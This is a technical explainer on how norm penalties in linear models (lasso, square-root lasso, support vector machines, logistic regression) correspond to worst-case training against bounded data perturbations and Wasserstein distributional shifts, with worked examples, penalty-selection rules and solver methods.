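Penalising the nuclear norm tends to produce low-rank matrices, just as penalising the l1 norm tends to produce zero weights. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank one and singular values 2 and 0. A 2 × 2 matrix with √2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank two and singular values √2 and √2. Both matrices have Frobenius norm 2, but the nuclear norm is 2 for the first and about 2.83 for the second.

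Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that this penalty also comes from an adversary. They assume that each observed rating may contain an error that depends linearly on all the entries of the true matrix. The adversary can choose any such dependence for which the total loss from the errors is at most λ‖Z‖_nuc for every matrix Z. The worst-case loss then equals the penalized loss, by the same proof as for the first row of the regression table.

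As with lasso, the set's definition already contains the penalty, although Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that one can instead define the same set using the rank of Z, for Z in a unit ball. It is still hard to say what kind of measurement would produce such errors.

A more natural assumption is that the errors in a user's ratings depend only on that user's own ratings. If the adversary has a Frobenius budget of λ for each user, the upper bound adds a penalty of λ times the Frobenius norm of Z to the loss. Bertsimas and Copenhaver state that this bound is exact, but it generally is not, because the adversary cannot choose how to divide the errors among the users. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two users. The first user's predictions are all zero and their error has norm 1, while the second user's predictions have norm 1 and match the true ratings. The adversary can add an error only for the second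 user, so the loss rises from 1 to √2 ≈ 1.41, while the bound is 2. Whether or not the bound is exact, this penalty shrinks the ratings without favouring low rank, so the robustness argument for the nuclear norm depends on letting one user's ratings affect another user's errors.

Robust principal component analysis is a related method that estimates a low-rank matrix Z from data in which a few entries may be badly wrong. It minimizes the sum of absolute errors plus a nuclear-norm penalty. Despite its name, it is not a robust version of ordinary principal component analysis, which uses squared errors. Perturbations that depend linearly on Z vanish when Z is zero, so the worst-case loss there equals the original loss. Such perturbations can add a penalty but cannot turn squared errors into absolute ones. The method is therefore the robust version only of a problem that already uses absolute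 errors.

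## What if the adversary may shift the whole data distribution?

The penalty in a support vector machine matches a shared-budget adversary only when no hyperplane separates the training data. That condition is not needed if the adversary can replace the training data with any nearby probability distribution. This stronger adversary also explains the norm penalty in logistic regression, and this approach led to a way of setting the penalty strength by statistical inference.

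### The distance between two distributions

In distributionally robust optimization, the learner treats the n training examples as a distribution that gives each one probability 1/n, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in some set around it. An early example, the minimax probability machine, defines the set by means and covariances. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, point out that such a set doesn't shrink to a single distribution, however many examples the learner collects. Other methods limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, note that this restricts the adversary to points already in the training data, so the adversary can reweight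 the examples but can't move them.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance. Suppose two training examples lie at 0 and 1, each with probability one half, and the adversary moves all the probability to 1. Half of the probability travels a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

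This is the type-1 distance. The type-p distance is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance travelled, which is about 0.71 here for p = 2. The type-∞ distance is the farthest that any of the probability must travel, which is 1 here. The distance between inputs can be measured in any norm, and for now the adversary cannot change the labels.

### Losses with a steepest slope

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, applied the type-1 distance to logistic regression, and their 2017 paper extends the result to any convex loss that is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant Lip. The hinge and logistic losses both have Lip = 1. If the inputs can take any value, the worst expected loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training data is, for every w,

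(1/n) Σ loss_i + ρ · Lip · ‖w‖_*

This is an equivalence in the strong sense, and the radius ρ is the penalty strength. Because ρ is an average per example, it corresponds to a shared budget of c = nρ.

The penalty is an upper bound for the same reason as in the support vector machine proof. To reach the bound, the adversary needs a place where the loss rises at its steepest rate. It can always find one by moving a small part of one example's probability very far.

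In the earlier example with x = 3, y = 1, w = 1 and b = 0, the hinge loss stayed at zero under a shared budget of 1. An adversary that can split the example's probability can move 10% of it by 10 units, where the score is −7 and the loss is 8, so the expected loss is 0.8. Moving 1% by 100 units gives 0.98. As the adversary moves a smaller fraction farther, the expected loss approaches the penalty of 1 without reaching it.

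Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the shared-budget adversary never does more damage than the distributional one, and that the two do equal damage if, for every w, some example already lies where the loss is steepest. When this condition fails, they know of no generally efficient way to compute the shared-budget worst case. For a fixed w, however, it can be found by trying the whole budget on each example in turn, because the total loss is convex in how far each example moves and the adversary therefore does best to use its whole budget on one example.

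The logistic loss approaches its steepest slope but never reaches it, so a shared budget always raises the average loss by less than the penalty. With one example at a score of 0, ‖w‖_* = 1 and a budget of 1, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.31, while the penalized loss is 1.69. The gap is negligible for larger datasets. With 1,000 such examples and an average movement of 0.1, the adversary can move one example by 100, which leaves the average loss less than 0.001 below the penalized loss.

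### The duality step

The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from. Duality makes the problem manageable by replacing the limit on average movement with a price γ for each unit of distance:

worst case = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + (1/n) Σ_i max over u of ( loss(u, y_i) − γ‖u − x_i‖ ) ]

The right-hand side is an upper bound because, for any distribution within the limit, the average movement is at most ρ, so the penalty for movement is at most γρ. Adding γρ and subtracting the penalty therefore cannot lower the adversary's result. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) uses Blanchet and Murthy's theorem that the best γ gives equality, even when some movements, such as changes of label, have infinite transport cost.

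Each example now has its own maximization. For a convex Lipschitz loss, if γ is below Lip‖w‖_*, moving the example far enough in the worst direction raises the loss by more than the penalty of γ times the distance moved, and the maximum is infinite. If γ is at least Lip‖w‖_*, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the maximum is the loss at the original example. The optimal γ is therefore Lip‖w‖_*, which gives the penalized loss.

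With the squared loss, the type-1 worst case is infinite for any nonzero w. An adversary that moves a probability m by a distance ρ/m stays within its limit, but adds roughly ρ²‖w‖_*²/m to the expected loss, which grows without bound as m shrinks. Blanchet and colleagues avoid this by charging for the squared distance, which amounts to using the type-2 distance. For a residual r_i and a price γ above ‖w‖_*², the maximum is

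γr_i² / (γ − ‖w‖_*²)

Averaging this over the examples, adding γρ² and minimizing over γ gives

worst case = (√MSE + ρ‖w‖_*)²

where MSE is the mean squared residual. (Blanchet and colleagues use the radius δ = ρ², so their penalty strength is √δ.) If the l-infinity norm measures distances between inputs, the penalty is ρ‖w‖_1, and the minimizer is the square-root lasso.

Xu and colleagues derived the same estimator by limiting how much each column of the data matrix can change. The same change is worst under both the column-wise and the distributional limits. It moves every feature of an example by the same amount, in proportion to that example's residual. If each column of the change has length ρ√n, the root-mean-square movement per example is exactly ρ, so the change also satisfies the distributional limit. In this case, the adversary can reach the worst case without moving a tiny probability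 very far.

### From a shared budget to a budget for each example

The order p controls how unevenly the adversary can spread its movements. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that for the squared loss and every p from 2 to ∞, the worst case is

max of (1/n) Σ (|r_i| + t_i‖w‖_*)², subject to t_i ≥ 0 and (1/n) Σ t_i^p ≤ ρ^p

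where t_i is the distance that example i moves. For p = ∞, the constraint becomes t_i ≤ ρ for each example, which is the per-example budget of adversarial training. Splitting an example's probability doesn't help here, because every part would make the same worst move.

For residuals of 0 and 4, ‖w‖_* = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the type-2 adversary moves only the second example, by about 0.71, and the mean squared residual rises from 8 to about 18.7. The type-∞ adversary can't move any example by more than 0.5, so it moves both by that amount, and the mean squared residual rises to 16.25.

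| Limit of ρ on | Loss | Worst-case loss | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance (type 1) | Convex and Lipschitz | mean loss + ρ·Lip·‖w‖_* | Norm-penalized support vector machine or logistic regression |
| Root-mean-square distance (type 2) | Squared | (√MSE + ρ‖w‖_*)² | Square-root lasso, if the l-infinity norm measures distance |
| Largest distance (type ∞) | Squared | mean of (\|r_i\| + ρ‖w‖_*)² | Adversarial training |

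### Which losses give an exact penalty?

In the first two rows, the loss grows at the same rate as the cost of moving. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend this to any type p, with losses that are the p-th power of a simpler function ℓ:

worst case = ( (mean of ℓ^p)^(1/p) + ρ‖w‖_* )^p

They also prove that only the losses they identify allow such an exact relation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) applies the identity to three functions of the residual or score t: |t|, max(0, t − τ) and max(0, |t| − τ). With p = 2, the first gives least squares and the second gives the squared hinge loss. The third ignores errors smaller than τ, as support vector regression does.

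An additive penalty is rare when the power of the loss doesn't match p. The mean absolute residual has one for every p, because every residual can already grow at the steepest rate, so the adversary gains nothing by moving some data points farther than others. Zhang and colleagues found another case in quantile regression, which predicts, for instance, a level that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. For that level, the loss, called the check loss, is 0.9 per unit when the prediction is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high.

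Let e be the most that the type-∞ adversary can move a residual. The worst-case loss at a residual r is the larger of 0.9(r + e) and 0.1(e − r), which is the original loss shifted sideways by 0.8e and raised by 0.18e. Raising the model's intercept by 0.8e undoes the sideways shift, leaving only a penalty of 0.18e. With the type-1 distance, the penalty is 0.9e and the intercept doesn't change. In both cases, robust training gives the same weights as penalized quantile regression.

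Zhang and colleagues prove that for p > 1, the check loss is the only convex loss, up to shifting and rescaling, for which an additive penalty appears once the intercept is optimized. The higher intercept may also be useful because estimates of high quantiles tend to be too low. In their numerical experiments, the robust version did better on new data than the penalized version when the radius was small.

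### Changing labels and bounded inputs

Keeping the labels fixed means assuming that the training labels contain no errors, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this belief untenable in most applications. They let the adversary flip a label at a cost of κ, in the same units as distance. For logistic regression the worst case becomes

min over γ ≥ ‖w‖_* of [ γρ + (1/n) Σ ( loss_i + max(0, s_i − κγ) ) ]

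where s_i is the score of example i. An infinite κ gives back the ordinary penalty.

Flipping an example's label raises its logistic loss by exactly its score, while moving the example by κ raises the loss by at most κ‖w‖_*. Flipping is therefore better for the adversary when the example lies farther than κ from the boundary on the correct side. If every example has a score of 5, ‖w‖_* = 1, κ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can flip 5% of the labels and add 0.25 to the average loss, compared with 0.1 if the labels are fixed. The extra term discourages very confident predictions, which produce the largest losses when the label is wrong.

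In regression, the adversary can change the targets too. If moving a target by one unit counts as a distance of κ, the penalty for a Lipschitz loss becomes ρ·Lip·max(‖w‖_*, 1/κ). When ‖w‖_* is below 1/κ, the penalty stays constant at ρ·Lip/κ, because the adversary does more damage by changing the targets than the features.

The other assumption is that inputs can take any value, although a pixel's brightness or a patient's blood sugar has natural limits. If the input in the example with x = 3 has to stay between −5 and 5, the best the adversary can do is move 1/8 of the probability to −5, where the loss is 6, so the expected loss is 0.75 instead of 1. The ordinary penalty is still a safe upper bound, but it accounts for inputs that can't occur. For the hinge loss and other piecewise linear losses, the exact worst case over bounded inputs has no simple penalty form, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh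 and colleagues give a convex program that computes it.

### Choosing the radius by statistical inference

A natural choice is a radius large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true expected loss with the same probability. The 2015 paper on logistic regression gives such a radius for distributions without heavy tails. For large n, the radius shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it with 10 features takes about 1,000 times as much data.

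Blanchet and colleagues only require the set to contain some distribution for which the true weights are optimal, even if it isn't the true distribution. For example, if we are estimating an average and the sample mean is off by 0.5, moving every data point by 0.5 produces a distribution with the correct mean, so a radius of 0.5 is enough. The error in the sample mean shrinks as 1/√n, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

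For least squares, the true weights are optimal when the noise is uncorrelated with every feature. In a sample, some correlation always arises by chance. Blanchet and colleagues calculate how far the data must move to remove it, a distance they call the robust Wasserstein profile function, and set the radius to a high quantile of that distance. Doubling the noise doubles the chance correlation but also doubles the effect of moving a feature, so the radius doesn't depend on the noise level. Stefansson and colleagues show that the same cancellation holds for every p from 2 to ∞.

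With standardized features and normal noise, the formula for the square-root lasso is

λ = (π/(π − 2)) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ gives quantiles of the standard normal distribution and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 300 features, 3,500 examples and 95% confidence, λ is about 0.175. The factor π/(π − 2) is about 2.75, but the theorem behind the formula requires only its square root, about 1.66, which would give 0.106. The published value is safe but larger than necessary.

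In simulations with 300 features, of which three mattered, this approach had a test error of 122.6 with 350 examples, compared with 117.3 for cross-validation and 702.7 for ordinary least squares. With 10,000 examples, the errors were 106.0 for this approach, 112.8 for cross-validation and 107.7 for least squares. Cross-validation was probably poorly tuned there, since it did worse than least squares. On a diabetes dataset with 64 predictors and 142 training examples, the errors were 0.60 for the new method, 0.57 for cross-validation and 1.38 for least squares. The new method predicted about as well as cross-validation while fitting the model only once.

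Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that sets whose radius shrinks as 1/√n are too small to contain the true distribution with constant confidence. The worst-case loss over such a set may still exceed the true loss, but we can no longer prove this just by showing that the set contains the true distribution.

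## How does adversarial training of a linear model differ from lasso and ridge?

Adversarial training perturbs each example separately, within a budget ε. For a linear model, the dual norm of the weights appears inside the worst-case loss, so the strength of the penalty depends on how well the model fits the data. With lasso and ridge, the user fixes that strength in advance. In regression the solutions are often close, but adversarial training has a practical advantage over lasso, because one can choose ε without knowing how noisy the targets are.

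### The worst-case loss for one example

For a convex loss, the adversary does best by shifting the prediction by the full ε‖w‖_* in one direction or the other. Ribeiro and colleagues work out which direction is worse. In regression it is away from the target, so the worst-case squared loss is, as before,

(|r_i| + ε‖w‖_*)²

The hinge and logistic losses never increase with the score s_i = y_i(w·x_i + b), so the adversary lowers the score as far as possible. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss at a score of s_i − ε‖w‖_*. For logistic regression, this is

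log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖_* − s_i))

### A penalty that weakens as the fit improves

The earlier expansion of this loss, averaged over the examples, is

MSE + 2ε‖w‖_* × (mean of |r_i|) + ε²‖w‖_*²

In the earlier example with residuals 3 and 4, w = (1, −2) and a limit of 0.5 on every entry, ε‖w‖_1 is 1.5. The mean squared residual is 12.5, the middle term adds 10.5 and the last term adds 2.25. If the same weights gave residuals of 0.3 and 0.4, the middle term would add only 1.05, and the total increase would fall from 12.75 to 3.3.

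We can also ask how much it costs to make the weights larger. If the residuals stay the same, the worst-case loss rises with ‖w‖_* at a rate of

2ε(mean of |r_i| + ε‖w‖_*)

which is 5 for the large residuals in the example and 1.85 for the small ones. Under lasso, the corresponding rate is λ, however good the fit. Ridge charges 2λ‖w‖_2, which depends on the weights but not on the residuals. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, use the same expansion to explain why adversarial training acts as a regularizer. They point out that the last term becomes negligible if ε shrinks as the dataset grows.

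Because the middle term multiplies the mean absolute residual by the norm, it also penalizes large absolute residuals, more strongly when the weights are large. The earlier dataset with a single feature, equal to 1 for one example and 0 for the other, shows both effects. With targets 2 and 1 and ε = 1/3, adversarial training gives a weight of 1.8, the same as lasso with λ = 0.2. If the second target, which the feature cannot help predict, rises from 1 to 2, the weight falls to 1.2, the same as lasso with λ = 0.8. The square-root lasso weight also falls, as in the earlier calculation, while the lasso and ridge weights stay the same at a fixed λ.

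When the model fits the training data exactly, only the small last term remains. This is why adversarial training with a small enough ε can fit the data exactly when there are more features than examples.

### Confident predictions escape the penalty

In classification, the strength of the penalty depends on the scores. The table shows the logistic loss when ε‖w‖_* = 1.

| Score | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
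|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 6.002 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

A penalty of ε‖w‖_* outside the loss would add the same amount for every example. Adversarial training adds almost that much for a badly misclassified example and almost nothing for one the model classifies correctly with high confidence. Differentiating the average worst-case loss shows that the effective penalty strength is ε times the average probability the model gives to the wrong label after the attack.

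Adversarial training differs most from lasso and ridge when the classes are well separated. Suppose there are two examples, x = 3 with label +1 and x = −3 with label −1, and let b = 0 and ε = 1. For w > 0, the attack reduces both margins from 3w to 2w. The worst-case logistic loss therefore keeps falling as w grows, and adversarial training has no finite solution. The average logistic loss plus a lasso penalty |w| has its minimum at w ≈ 0.23. If ε is greater than 3, the adversary can move both examples across the boundary, and the best adversarially trained weight is zero.

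*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared adversarial training with weight decay, the usual neural network term for a penalty on the size of the weights, in logistic regression. It generated attacks with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to choose the direction that increases the loss for each input feature, then moves the feature by ε in that direction. In a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the input is a multiple of the weight vector w, so the method finds the exact worst change under an l-infinity limit.

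Their best-known figures are for a maxout network, a type of neural network, which misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples on MNIST with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) recounts that adversarial training lowered this error rate to 17.9%. These numbers are now of historical interest and don't show what adversarial training does for a linear model.

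In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) described adversarial training of linear models as "less useful, very similar to weight decay", because a linear model cannot learn a step function. A neural network can keep its output nearly constant around each training example and change it sharply in between. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can be made less sensitive to a given attack only by reducing the dual norm of the weights. The comparison with weight decay is fair when many examples lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, but the two-example dataset shows that it can fail badly when the classes are far apart.

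### When the solutions match lasso or ridge

In regression, Ribeiro and colleagues identify a case where the match is exact. Suppose the targets are all positive, every feature has mean zero, the model has no intercept, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every residual is then positive, so the mean absolute residual is just the mean residual. This equals the mean target ȳ, because the predictions average to zero. The worst-case loss becomes

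MSE + (ε‖w‖_* + ȳ)² − ȳ²

The penalty now depends only on the norm. Under an l-infinity limit the solution is therefore also a lasso solution, with

λ = 2ε(ȳ + ε‖w‖_1)

Under an l2 limit on the perturbations, the adversarially trained model is a ridge solution for some λ. As with the unsquared losses, calculating λ requires knowing the solution first. No prediction exceeds its target in magnitude if ‖w‖_* is at most the smallest |y_i|/‖x_i‖ over all the examples.

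Because the model has no intercept, the average residual stays at ȳ however well the features predict the differences between cases, so the penalty cannot weaken much as the fit improves. People usually fit an intercept or subtract the mean from the targets, but the residuals then have both signs and the exact result no longer applies.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the match on a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and 10 variables, such as age and body mass index. The target measures disease progression one year later and is positive for every patient. They plot each weight against the l1 norm of the weight vector as the penalty or ε varies. The plots for lasso and for adversarial training with an l-infinity limit look almost identical, even where some predictions exceed their targets.

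To explain the similarity more generally, they argue that the solutions approximately match in large samples whenever the features have a distribution symmetric about zero. Their argument requires the product of each example's features and the sign of its residual to average to zero. This would be true if the signs were independent of the features, but shrinking the weights makes them dependent. For example, suppose a feature is always 1 or −1 and the target is twice the feature. If the weight is 1, each residual equals the feature, so every product is 1.

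Another argument works if the features and targets are jointly normal with mean zero and the sample is large. The residuals are then normal for any weights, so the mean absolute residual is about 0.8 times the root-mean-square residual. This means the worst-case loss depends only on the mean squared residual and the norm, and increases with both. The weights that minimize it must therefore have the smallest mean squared residual among all weights with the same or smaller norm, which makes them a lasso or ridge solution for some λ.

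In small samples the ratio can vary with the weights, and the match may fail, as in the earlier two-feature example.

### When the weights become zero

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training sets every weight to zero exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖_1

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the adversary. To see why, start from w = 0, where the residuals are the targets, and add a small weight vector w. The sum of squared residuals falls by about 2w·(Xᵀy), which is at most 2‖w‖_*‖Xᵀy‖. The adversary's contribution rises by about 2ε‖w‖_*‖y‖_1. Once ε reaches the threshold, no small change in the weights can help, and because the problem is convex, no large change can either.

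In the dataset with one feature and targets 2 and 1, the threshold is 2/3. If the second target is 2, the threshold falls to 1/2.

Ridge has no threshold beyond which every weight is zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compares ridge with adversarial training under an l2 limit on the diabetes data. The ridge weights shrink gradually as λ rises, while the adversarially trained weights all drop to zero at an ε of about 0.3.

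With an l-infinity limit, individual weights reach zero before the rest, as they do in lasso. Let r̃_i be the residual after the attack, which has the same sign as r_i and size |r_i| + ε‖w‖_1. If no residual is exactly zero, differentiating the worst-case loss shows that feature j can have zero weight when

|x_j·r̃| ≤ ε‖r̃‖_1

This condition holds when the adversary can remove the feature's correlation with the attacked residuals by changing the feature by at most ε in each example. The square-root lasso has a similar condition, but it uses the ordinary residuals and their l2 norm.

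### Choosing ε without knowing the noise level

Suppose the targets come from a linear model with true weights w° and added noise e. Lasso should ignore chance correlations between the features and the noise. In the usual theory, λ is therefore set somewhat above the largest such correlation, which is proportional to the noise level σ. Because σ is rarely known in practice, Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang introduced the square-root lasso in 2011 to avoid having to know it.

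Adversarial training with an l-infinity limit also lets us choose ε without knowing the noise level. At the true weights, the residuals are the noise e. Giving feature j a little weight reduces the squared loss in proportion to |x_j·e| but increases the middle term of the worst-case loss in proportion to ε‖e‖_1. Fitting the noise therefore doesn't reduce the worst-case loss if ε is at least the largest |x_j·e| divided by ‖e‖_1. The noise level cancels out of this ratio, as it does for the radius of the square-root lasso.

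Theorem 2 in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper uses three times this ratio, to leave room for the rest of the proof. For any ε above that value,

(1/n)‖X(ŵ − w°)‖_2² ≤ 8ε‖w°‖_1 (‖e‖_1/n + 10ε‖w°‖_1)

where ŵ are the adversarially trained weights. The left-hand side is the prediction error on the training inputs, measured against the noise-free targets. If the noise is normal and no entry of the data matrix exceeds M in absolute value, an ε proportional to M√(log d / n) is large enough with high probability. The number of features enters only through its logarithm, so going from 1,000 features to 1,000,000 multiplies ε by about 1.4.

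This bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Xie and Huo obtain a faster rate under stronger assumptions. They assume that only s of the true weights are nonzero and that the data matrix satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that no small group of features is nearly a linear combination of the others. The error is then of order s log d / n, so halving it takes about twice as much data. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better rate for all sparse weight vectors. Lasso and the square-root lasso also achieve the s log d / n rate.

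We can't infer the size of the error at practical sample sizes from the rate alone. Xie and Huo's bound contains the term 192 × 164 × (s log d / n) × ‖w°‖_2², which is about 2,900‖w°‖_2² with 500 examples, 10,000 features and 5 nonzero weights. If the features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, a model that always predicts zero has an error thousands of times smaller than the bound. This term remains even when there is no noise, so the bound is not proportional to the noise level, although ε doesn't depend on the noise level.

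Their recommended ε is also large, between five and six times √(log d / n), or about 0.75 standard deviations of each feature in the same example. By the zero threshold, all the weights are zero at that radius unless some feature has a correlation of about 0.6 or more with the target (for roughly normal targets). Ribeiro and colleagues also found the factor of 3 in their theorem too conservative and used 0.5 in their experiments.

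Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use a more practical default for ε. They simulate many vectors ξ of standard normal noise, compute ‖Xᵀξ‖_∞/‖ξ‖_1 for each, and set ε to the 95th percentile. This is the zero threshold from above, with noise in place of the targets. If the targets are just normal noise, adversarial training sets every weight to zero with 95% probability. For 500 examples and 10,000 independent features, the default is about 0.26 standard deviations, and a feature needs a correlation of only about 0.2 with the target to get any weight.

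They tested the default on data from 504 lines of wheat, predicting a trait of the plant from its genome. The coefficient of determination R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average, was 0.35, compared with 0.38 for lasso with cross-validation. The ranges across resampled data overlapped heavily. They also attacked the test inputs of seven other datasets with an l-infinity budget of 0.2, and the adversarially trained model had a higher R² than lasso on all of them. The gap was largest on the abalone dataset (0.18 against −0.37) and smallest on the diamonds dataset (0.64 against 0.61). The adversarially trained model was expected to do better here, since cross-validation had tuned lasso for unchanged inputs.

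These defaults suit a user who wants accurate predictions on clean data. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, distinguish this aim from defence against an attacker of fixed strength. For clean accuracy, ε can shrink as 1/√n. Going from 500 to 50,000 examples lowers the default from 0.26 to about 0.026, which would give little protection against an attacker who can still change every feature by 0.2.

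Xie and Huo also consider features that come in groups, such as genes that act together in a pathway. Their adversary can change each group of features by a vector of limited l2 length. The dual norm is a sum of the l2 lengths of the weights in each group, so whole groups tend to get zero weight. When the true weights have this pattern, the error bound is better than for the ordinary l-infinity adversary.

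### Computing the solution

With the inner maximum gone, adversarial training for regression is a standard convex problem:

min over w, t, z of Σ t_i², subject to t_i ≥ |r_i| + εz and z ≥ ‖w‖_*

Adversarial training of a linear model is a quadratic program for an l-infinity adversary and a second-order cone program for an l2 adversary. CVXPY, a Python package, passes such problems to general-purpose solvers, which are accurate but slow when there are many features. CVXPY had not finished after a day on the full wheat data, while the specialized method that Ribeiro and colleagues propose took less than five minutes.

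Their method replaces the problem with a series of ridge regressions. It relies on an identity for any positive numbers a and b:

(a + b)² = min over η between 0 and 1 of [ a²/η + b²/(1 − η) ]

The minimum is at η = a/(a + b). For a = 3 and b = 1, η is 0.75 and the two terms are 12 and 4, which add up to 16. In adversarial training with an l2 limit, a is |r_i| and b is ε‖w‖_2, so the best split for example i is

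η_i = |r_i| / (|r_i| + ε‖w‖_2)

If we hold these splits fixed, the objective becomes

Σ r_i²/η_i + ε²‖w‖_2² Σ 1/(1 − η_i)

which is ridge regression with a weight of 1/η_i on each example. The algorithm solves this ridge problem, recalculates the splits from the new weights, and repeats. The objective is convex in w and the splits together, so the alternation converges to the solution.

On the dataset with one feature, targets 2 and 1, and ε = 1/3, the iteration starts at w = 1 and moves to 1.2, 1.35 and 1.46 in the first three rounds. At the solution, w = 1.8, the splits are 0.25 and 0.625. These give example weights of 4 and 1.6 and a ridge penalty of 0.444w². The ridge solution is then 8/4.444 = 1.8, so another round leaves w unchanged.

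For an l-infinity limit, the same identity splits each square into d + 1 parts, one for the residual and one for each ε|w_j|. Features with small weights get a heavy penalty in the next round, which drives many of those weights to zero. Examples with small residuals get a large weight, which explains why adversarial training often fits some examples exactly. Computing these penalties and example weights involves dividing by numbers close to zero, so the algorithm adds a tiny constant to keep the calculation stable.

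Anyone implementing the method from the papers should check two formulas. The weight update in the 2024 paper omits ε in front of the weight norm. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* prints the reciprocal of η instead of η. With a = 3 and b = 1, that would give splits of 4/3 and 4, but the splits in that paper must add up to 1.

Ridge regression has a closed-form solution. The time needed to compute it grows with the cube of either the number of samples n or the number of features d, depending on how the solution is written. With 504 plants and many thousands of genetic markers, the version that is cubic in n is faster. When n and d are both large, Ribeiro and colleagues solve each ridge problem only approximately, since the next round will change the problem.

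For logistic regression, the difficulty is that the l1 norm has corners wherever a weight is zero, which slows down gradient descent. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce an extra variable t and minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(t − s_i)), subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖_*

This objective is smooth, and its minimum has t = ε‖w‖_* because a larger t only raises the loss. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves w and t to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For the l1 norm, this requires little more than sorting the weights. After k steps the error is of order 1/k, or 1/k² with standard acceleration, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original form.

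## Does robustness explain why regularized models generalize?

A norm penalty protects a linear model against bounded changes to its training data. Xu and colleagues argue that this robustness explains why the model is accurate on new data, and they use it to prove that support vector machines generalize as the sample size goes to infinity. At ordinary sample sizes, however, their argument gives almost no guarantee once there are more than a few features.

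### The test set as a disturbed copy of the training set

Suppose we can match every test example with a different training example that has the same label, and the distances between matched examples add up to c. By the upper bound from the support vector machine proof, the total hinge loss on the test set is at most the total on the training set plus c‖w‖_*. This sum is the objective that a norm-penalized support vector machine minimizes.

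This argument doesn't depend on how many classifiers the learner considered, or on the examples being independent draws from one distribution. The textbook account of regularization, in which the penalty limits the complexity of the model, depends on both. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues even call robustness "the reason regularized SVMs generalize well". But the bound is only useful if c is small, and nothing so far guarantees that.

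### The consistency proof

To show that test examples are close to training examples, Xu and colleagues bring back the usual assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. They take n training examples and n test examples from a bounded region and fix a small distance ε. A training example and a test example can be paired if they have the same label and lie within ε of each other in l2 norm, and each example can belong to only one pair.

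They then divide the region into cubes of side ε/√d, with a separate set of cubes for each label. The diagonal of such a cube is ε, so a training example and a test example in the same cell can form a pair. The number of cells, T, doesn't depend on n. As n grows, the two sets put nearly the same fraction of their examples into each cell, and the unpaired fraction u goes to zero. The probability that u is at least q is at most

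2^(T+1) exp(−nq²/8)

With one feature between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, there are 20 cells. If all cells are equally likely, about 8% of the test examples have no partner when n is 1,000, and less than 1% when n is 100,000.

The scores of two paired examples differ by at most ε‖w‖_2, so the test example's hinge loss exceeds its partner's by at most that much. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, and an unpaired test example adds at most one error. Therefore

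test error ≤ u + ε‖w‖_2 + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

With u = 0.08, ε = 0.1, ‖w‖_2 = 2 and a mean hinge loss of 0.15, the test error is at most 0.43.

The last two terms are the support vector machine's objective with penalty strength ε. As n grows, the proof shrinks ε slowly enough that u/ε still goes to zero. If the kernel is rich enough to approximate any continuous function, the error then approaches the Bayes risk, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Steinwart proved this in 2005 with arguments from complexity and stability. Xu and colleagues keep most of his proof but replace those arguments with the pairing argument.

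In the example schedule that Xu and colleagues give, the number of cells grows very slowly, no faster than about n^(1/8)/ln 2. With 10 features, just cutting each feature's range in half creates 2,048 cells, which the schedule doesn't allow until n exceeds 10^25. Other schedules may be faster, but this one is enough for a proof about the limit.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that robustness is the reason for good generalization. The bound holds for every w and b, including weights found without a penalty. The penalty matters only because it keeps ‖w‖_2 small, as in the textbook account. The proof also needs only the upper bound, which holds for separable data too, and not the full equivalence between the support vector machine and training against an adversary.

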